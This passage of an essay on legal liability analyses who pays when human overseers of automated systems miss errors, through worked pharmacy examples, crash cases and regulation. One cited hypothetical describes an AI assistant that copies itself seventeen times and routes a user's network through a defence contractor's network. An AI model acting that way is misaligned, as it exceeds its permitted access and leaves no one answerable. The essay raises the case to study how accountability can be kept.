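In practice the hospital usually pays for its pharmacist's carelessness. It can discipline or retrain the pharmacist, and it can change the catch rates by redesigning the job. But under all three rules it pays only when someone is careless.

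The screen in an earlier example makes pharmacists enter their own dose first and raises D from 0.3 to 0.45. If pharmacists lapse on one order in five, and the new screen doesn't help when they lapse, the averages per order are as follows.

| | Ordinary screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | €740 | €620 |
| Hospital pays under avoidability | €0 | €0 |
| Hospital pays under full liability for risk increase | €180 | €180 |
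| Hospital pays under proportional liability | €40 | €70 |

The new screen prevents €120 of harm per order but never reduces what the hospital pays. Under proportional liability the hospital pays more, because each lapse now misses a better chance of catching the error. Proportional liability therefore gives overseers the right incentive within a given role but gives their employer a reason to keep them less able to catch errors.

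Insurance might help. Htin expects insurers to charge firms more for risky systems and to collect accident data that a single firm might miss or hide. But an insurer that pays only for lapses has no more reason than the hospital to care about errors that diligent pharmacists miss.

An overseer's employer or insurer cannot serve a criminal sentence for them. With L at 0.1, a prosecutor who has to prove avoidability with 95% certainty needs a D above 0.955, so a pharmacist checking for hard errors could not be convicted of homicide. Under the risk-increase approach, the same pharmacist faces a full homicide conviction even if there was only a 22% chance that diligence would have prevented the death, because a court cannot convict in proportion to that chance. The threat of conviction would make some people more careful and drive others out of the job, while the employer who designed the role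 would lose little. Discipline or an endangerment charge can deter lapses without requiring proof of avoidability or imposing a full homicide conviction, as long as someone detects the lapses that hurt nobody.

### Weak roles and missing records

The avoidability approach can reward an employer for making oversight worse. With L at 0.1, the attributable fraction exceeds one half only if D is above 0.55. A hospital whose diligent pharmacists catch 56% of errors pays in full for every injury that follows a lapse, but it would pay nothing if they caught 54%. If pharmacists lapse on one order in five, that drop saves the hospital €180 per order and costs patients €16. Few hospitals would plan this, but one that cuts staff or buys a cheaper screen gets the same benefit without intending it.

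Missing records have a similar effect. The patient has to prove what a careful reader would have noticed, and no expert can judge that without knowing what was on the screen. A hospital that never measures its catch rates also avoids producing evidence of a high D. Poor logs help the hospital less under the risk-increase approach, because the patient does not have to show that diligence would probably have prevented the injury. But the patient still has to prove the lapse, and the log may be the best evidence of it. Both approaches therefore need a rule that a missing record counts against whoever should have kept it.

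### Needless intervention

The risk-increase approach also has drawbacks. In the first example, the overseer would answer for every injury that follows a lapse, even though 78% of those injuries would have happened anyway and the overseer has no say over the screen, the staffing or the software.

The risk-increase approach can also encourage people to reject correct output. Suppose an order has a 1-in-2,000 chance of a harmful error, so that approving it causes €50 of harm on average. Sending it back to the doctor costs €80 in time and delay, so the pharmacist should approve it. But someone might sue the pharmacist over an injury, and nobody will sue over the delay. Under the avoidability approach, the pharmacist could reply that more checking would probably have found nothing. The risk-increase approach removes that defence, which makes rejecting the order more attractive.

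Some overseers risk blame whatever they decide. Htin describes social workers who use software to predict risks to children. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child is hurt, but also for discrimination if they follow the software and it discriminates. An employer can reduce this pressure by stating when overseers should intervene and by counting needless overrides as well as missed errors.

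### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives an example in which a medical chatbot recommends medicines a patient should not take and people blame the nurse who was supposed to catch the mistake.

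One of Elish's main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators, misled by their instruments, thought there was too much water and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. Press reports blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, and managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble. The accident also shows the danger of needless intervention, since the plant would have been safer if the operators had left the pumps running.

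The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, is harder to judge. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. A pilot with good training for such a stall could have recovered easily, but the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated planes. D is therefore high if we compare them with well-trained pilots and low if we compare them with pilots of similar experience. If the airline chose the training, it is fairer to compare the crew with similar pilots, and the comparison with well-trained pilots is better used as evidence against the airline.

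Elish writes about public blame in America, not legal liability, so her cases do not prove that courts make the same mistake. She also gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and the press blamed the computer, partly because months of investigation had already pointed to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents.

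Experiments suggest that the public does not always single out the human for blame. In three studies reported in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), people blamed machine drivers substantially, often as much as they blamed human drivers in similar roles. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites research in which people held manufacturers and the government more responsible for a crash by a self-driving car than for one by a human driver.

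Managers may be less forgiving. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) tested a model that measures how much an operator contributes beyond what an automated system would do alone. In two scenarios the best an operator could do was follow every alert, so this contribution was zero, but senior managers still considered the operators much more responsible than the model indicated. Managers' judgments matter because an employer can dismiss an overseer without proving causation in court.

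A poorly designed system also does not excuse every lapse. *What's my role?* (2024) concludes that the safety driver in the Tempe crash was blameworthy for poor monitoring, and that an earlier warning would have given her more time and countered her complacency. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) sensibly holds that it is unfair to hold people morally responsible if they could not practically have acted otherwise or did not understand the situation well enough. That test would not excuse a pharmacist for failing to read an order they had time to read, but it may excuse them from blame for the injury.

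The avoidability approach protects such a pharmacist in court, but it does not make the hospital or the software company liable instead. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's later work on accident law to this problem. If several parties could each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability will do too little to prevent it. At present, the human who approves the last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the component that caused the error often is not.

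### Time, information and authority

In MIT Technology Review, Elish advises regulators to consider whether the job they expect of a safety driver is reasonable. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, likewise warn against carelessly adding a human to an automated process. People can play many roles in such a process, and lawmakers should decide which one they want before writing the rule.

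An overseer who is supposed to catch errors needs time to do the check that would reveal them. If opening a patient's record and comparing the dates takes 90 seconds, checking 400 orders takes ten hours. A hospital with one pharmacist on an eight-hour shift then has to hire another, accept fewer orders or limit the check to riskier drugs.

Some useful checks are designed to take longer. Htin recommends "friction" in high-stakes work, such as making a judge enter reasons before seeing a computer's risk score. He also wants screens to show when the software's output is uncertain or the case is unlike those it was trained on. For the pharmacist, putting the date of the kidney test beside the dose might help more than either.

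The overseer also needs real authority to stop the system. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may offer "pseudo-choices", which make humans appear to be in control without giving them a useful alternative. For example, a pharmacist has a pseudo-choice if they can reject an order only with a manager's signature and the manager never signs. Adding more buttons to the screen would make the pharmacist look more responsible without making patients safer.

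Training should include practice in handling failures. Htin cites a 2021 crash in Indonesia in which pilots did not notice for several minutes that their plane's automatic throttle was malfunctioning. He argues that employers should rehearse such failures with their staff and that not doing so is negligent. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls the design of the work itself an overlooked part of oversight and notes that the overseer may be an expert in the subject or someone trained to detect AI failures. An expert such as a pharmacist knows what a safe dose looks like but may not know that the software sometimes uses old test results.

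### Measuring D with planted errors

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking whether human oversight works. An auditor can use a checklist, asking whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseers are trained, or can test whether overseers detect errors and override them. Checklists are cheaper, but a role in which diligent people catch only 5% of errors could easily pass one.

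A hospital can run such a test by planting wrong orders among real ones and blocking the planted orders before they reach a nurse. If pharmacists catch 30 out of 100, the true catch rate probably lies between about 21% and 40%. The planted errors should resemble real ones, and the hospital should report separate catch rates for different kinds of error.

Unannounced tests measure ordinary work, which includes lapses. If pharmacists lapse on one order in five, with D at 0.3 and L at 0.1, they catch 26% of the planted errors. Treating this figure as D would lower the attributable fraction from 22% to about 18% and so understate the harm from each lapse. The hospital therefore also needs sessions in which pharmacists have time and instructions to check every order properly. People who know they are being tested may do better than diligent people on an ordinary day, so the true D probably lies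 between the two results.

Tests can also show how much of the problem comes from the software. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised crossover study of 40 clinicians diagnosing knee injuries from scans, which attributed 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help to automation bias. In a crossover study, the same people work under different conditions, so differences in skill between them affect the results less. If pharmacists miss more errors when they can see the software's dose than when they can't, telling them to concentrate is a poor solution.

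Langer and colleagues point out that testing takes expertise and money, that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat a test after a software update or a change of staff. Sometimes, as with the hiring software, there is also no agreed right answer. They suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the result is unclear. Requiring the experiment from the start would be safer for a role that protects people from serious injury.

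An employer may not want the results, because a measured D of 0.3 helps a pharmacist who faces a claim but shows that the hospital relied on a check that misses most errors. Overseers and injured patients should therefore have a right to see the figures, and a hospital that never tested the role should not benefit from the resulting doubt about whether diligence would have prevented the harm.

### Logs that allow a replay

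Test results describe typical errors. Replaying a particular order with other pharmacists, as in the hospital's batch test, works only if they see it as the original pharmacist saw it. So the log should record the patient data the software used, the software version, what the screen showed, what the pharmacist opened, how long they spent on it, and how many orders were waiting.

A larger replay makes it easier for a civil court to tell whether the true detection rate, D, is above one half. If 4 out of 12 pharmacists catch the error, D could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 65%, which leaves the court unsure. If 12 out of 40 catch it, the range is about 17% to 47%. When the overseer approved the order unread, the attributable fraction equals D, so the larger replay supports a finding that reading the order would probably not have helped.

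The design of an oversight role also has to settle who controls the data. Gless (2022), in *Jahrbuch zum Strassenverkehrsrecht 2022*, points out that human drivers may have to defend themselves in court after a crash, while manufacturers still largely decide what data a car's assistance systems generate and store. An overseer in that position may depend on the developer for evidence that the developer was at fault. Storing the data independently would help, as would giving the overseer a right to the complete log.

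AI agents make this harder because several of them may contribute to one action. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a person who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant creates seventeen copies of itself and works with other companies' agents, and the person's home network ends up using a defence contractor's network. When investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that authorised one of the proposed routes. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law must be able to connect each action to a responsible human. If there is an overseer, the log also has to show which of these steps they were asked to approve.

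Logs should record overseers' successes as well as their failures. A criticism published on AIhub is that Elish's concept concerns blame after a failure and misses the corrections workers make every day. On this view, workers' expertise keeps the system reliable, but that reliability is credited to the system. If a hospital records only the errors a pharmacist misses, a court may see one injury and none of the hundreds of mistakes the pharmacist stopped.

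### Fixing when a human must act

A written statement of which errors an overseer should catch, and by what steps, helps under both approaches. Under the avoidability approach, it can fix the lawful alternative in advance, as a provider's instructions can. Under the risk-increase approach, it sets the level of risk that the law permits. An employer could abuse this by requiring pharmacists to catch every error, so the statement should include the measured catch rate for each kind of error. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* predicts that until the EU's oversight duties begin in late 2027, contracts will determine whether human backup is real, if anything does. A hospital could therefore demand such a statement from its software supplier now.

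German road traffic law offers two models of oversight. Since 2017, it has let drivers hand control to an automated system in certain conditions and turn their attention away from the road. But Gless explains that they must stay alert enough to take over when the system prompts them to, or when it is obvious that the conditions for automated driving no longer exist. A 2021 amendment also allowed driverless cars in approved areas. A "technical supervisor", who need not be in the car, must be able to approve a different manoeuvre or switch off the automated driving when the car signals a need. The vehicle's keeper must make sure someone performs this role.

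Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines more clearly when the person in the driving seat is responsible. While an authorised car is driving itself, this "user-in-charge" is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives. If a human needs to take over, the car must issue a "transition demand" and allow enough time to respond. The immunity ends when that time runs out, but the car must still deal safely with a person who does not respond.

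The German rule covers some dangers that the car fails to report, such as heavy snow, but it leaves a court to decide what was obvious to someone who was allowed to look away. The British rule makes the lapse much easier to identify, and engineers can measure how many people take over in time, but nobody has to watch for a hazard that the car misses. In Tempe the first alert came 0.2 seconds before the crash, far too late for a useful handover. Neither rule was written for a test car with an operator whose job was to watch the road, but the crash shows why a fixed trigger works only if the system is good at detecting its own problems.

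The same choice exists in the hospital. Instead of making pharmacists check every order, it could have them check only those the software flags for relying on old tests or containing unusual doses. Suppose the software flags 600 out of 1,000 harmful errors, and pharmacists with time to investigate catch 90% of those. They stop 540 errors, compared with 300 if they check everything with a D of 0.3. But if the software flags only 200, they stop 180. At these rates, the fixed trigger is safer only if the software flags more than a third of the harmful errors. The hospital has to answer for the errors the software doesn't flag.

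### Making the deployer pay

When D is low, the case for moving liability from the overseer to the deployer is strong. Htin would treat a deployer as negligent if it gives a person an oversight job without designing the work around what people can do. For instance, if a hospital buys AI because it detects tumours that doctors cannot see, it makes little sense to rely on a doctor to check each result by eye.

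Proving the hospital negligent may not be enough, because the patient must still show causation. The better screen would have prevented only 21% of the injuries that happen under diligent pharmacists, so a patient would still lose under the avoidability approach. Proportional liability works much better, as long as it applies to the hospital's choice of screen and not just to the pharmacist's lapse. The hospital would then expect to pay 21% of €700, or about €150, per carefully read order, which matches the harm that the better screen would have prevented.

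Strict liability would be simpler because no court would need to estimate D. The hospital would pay for every harmful error that its oversight failed to stop. In the earlier example, buying the new screen would cut the hospital's costs from €740 to €620 per order, so it would gain the full benefit of the improvement. The hospital could recover money from the software company if their contract allowed it, which matters because the company may be able to fix the error more cheaply than any hospital can catch it.

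However, this strict liability rule would lead some hospitals to keep using a more dangerous method. Even if doctors working without AI make more harmful errors than the supervised system does, a hospital would pay for all of the system's errors but only for the doctors' negligent ones. Htin prefers a negligence rule partly because he thinks strict liability for unforeseeable risks would burden innovation, though he is mainly concerned with developers. A legislature could reduce the problem by limiting strict liability to uses where the deployer cites human oversight as a safeguard but cannot show by testing that the oversight works.

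This argument covers compensation but not punishment. Gless explains that Swiss criminal law requires personal guilt and so rules out strict liability. She also warns that exempting drivers entirely from criminal liability would leave the public bearing the risks of the new technology unless manufacturers faced more liability. Overseers should therefore still answer for their own lapses. A hospital that pays for every missed error has good reason to discipline a pharmacist who approves orders without reading them, and it can do so without proving that reading them would have caught an error.
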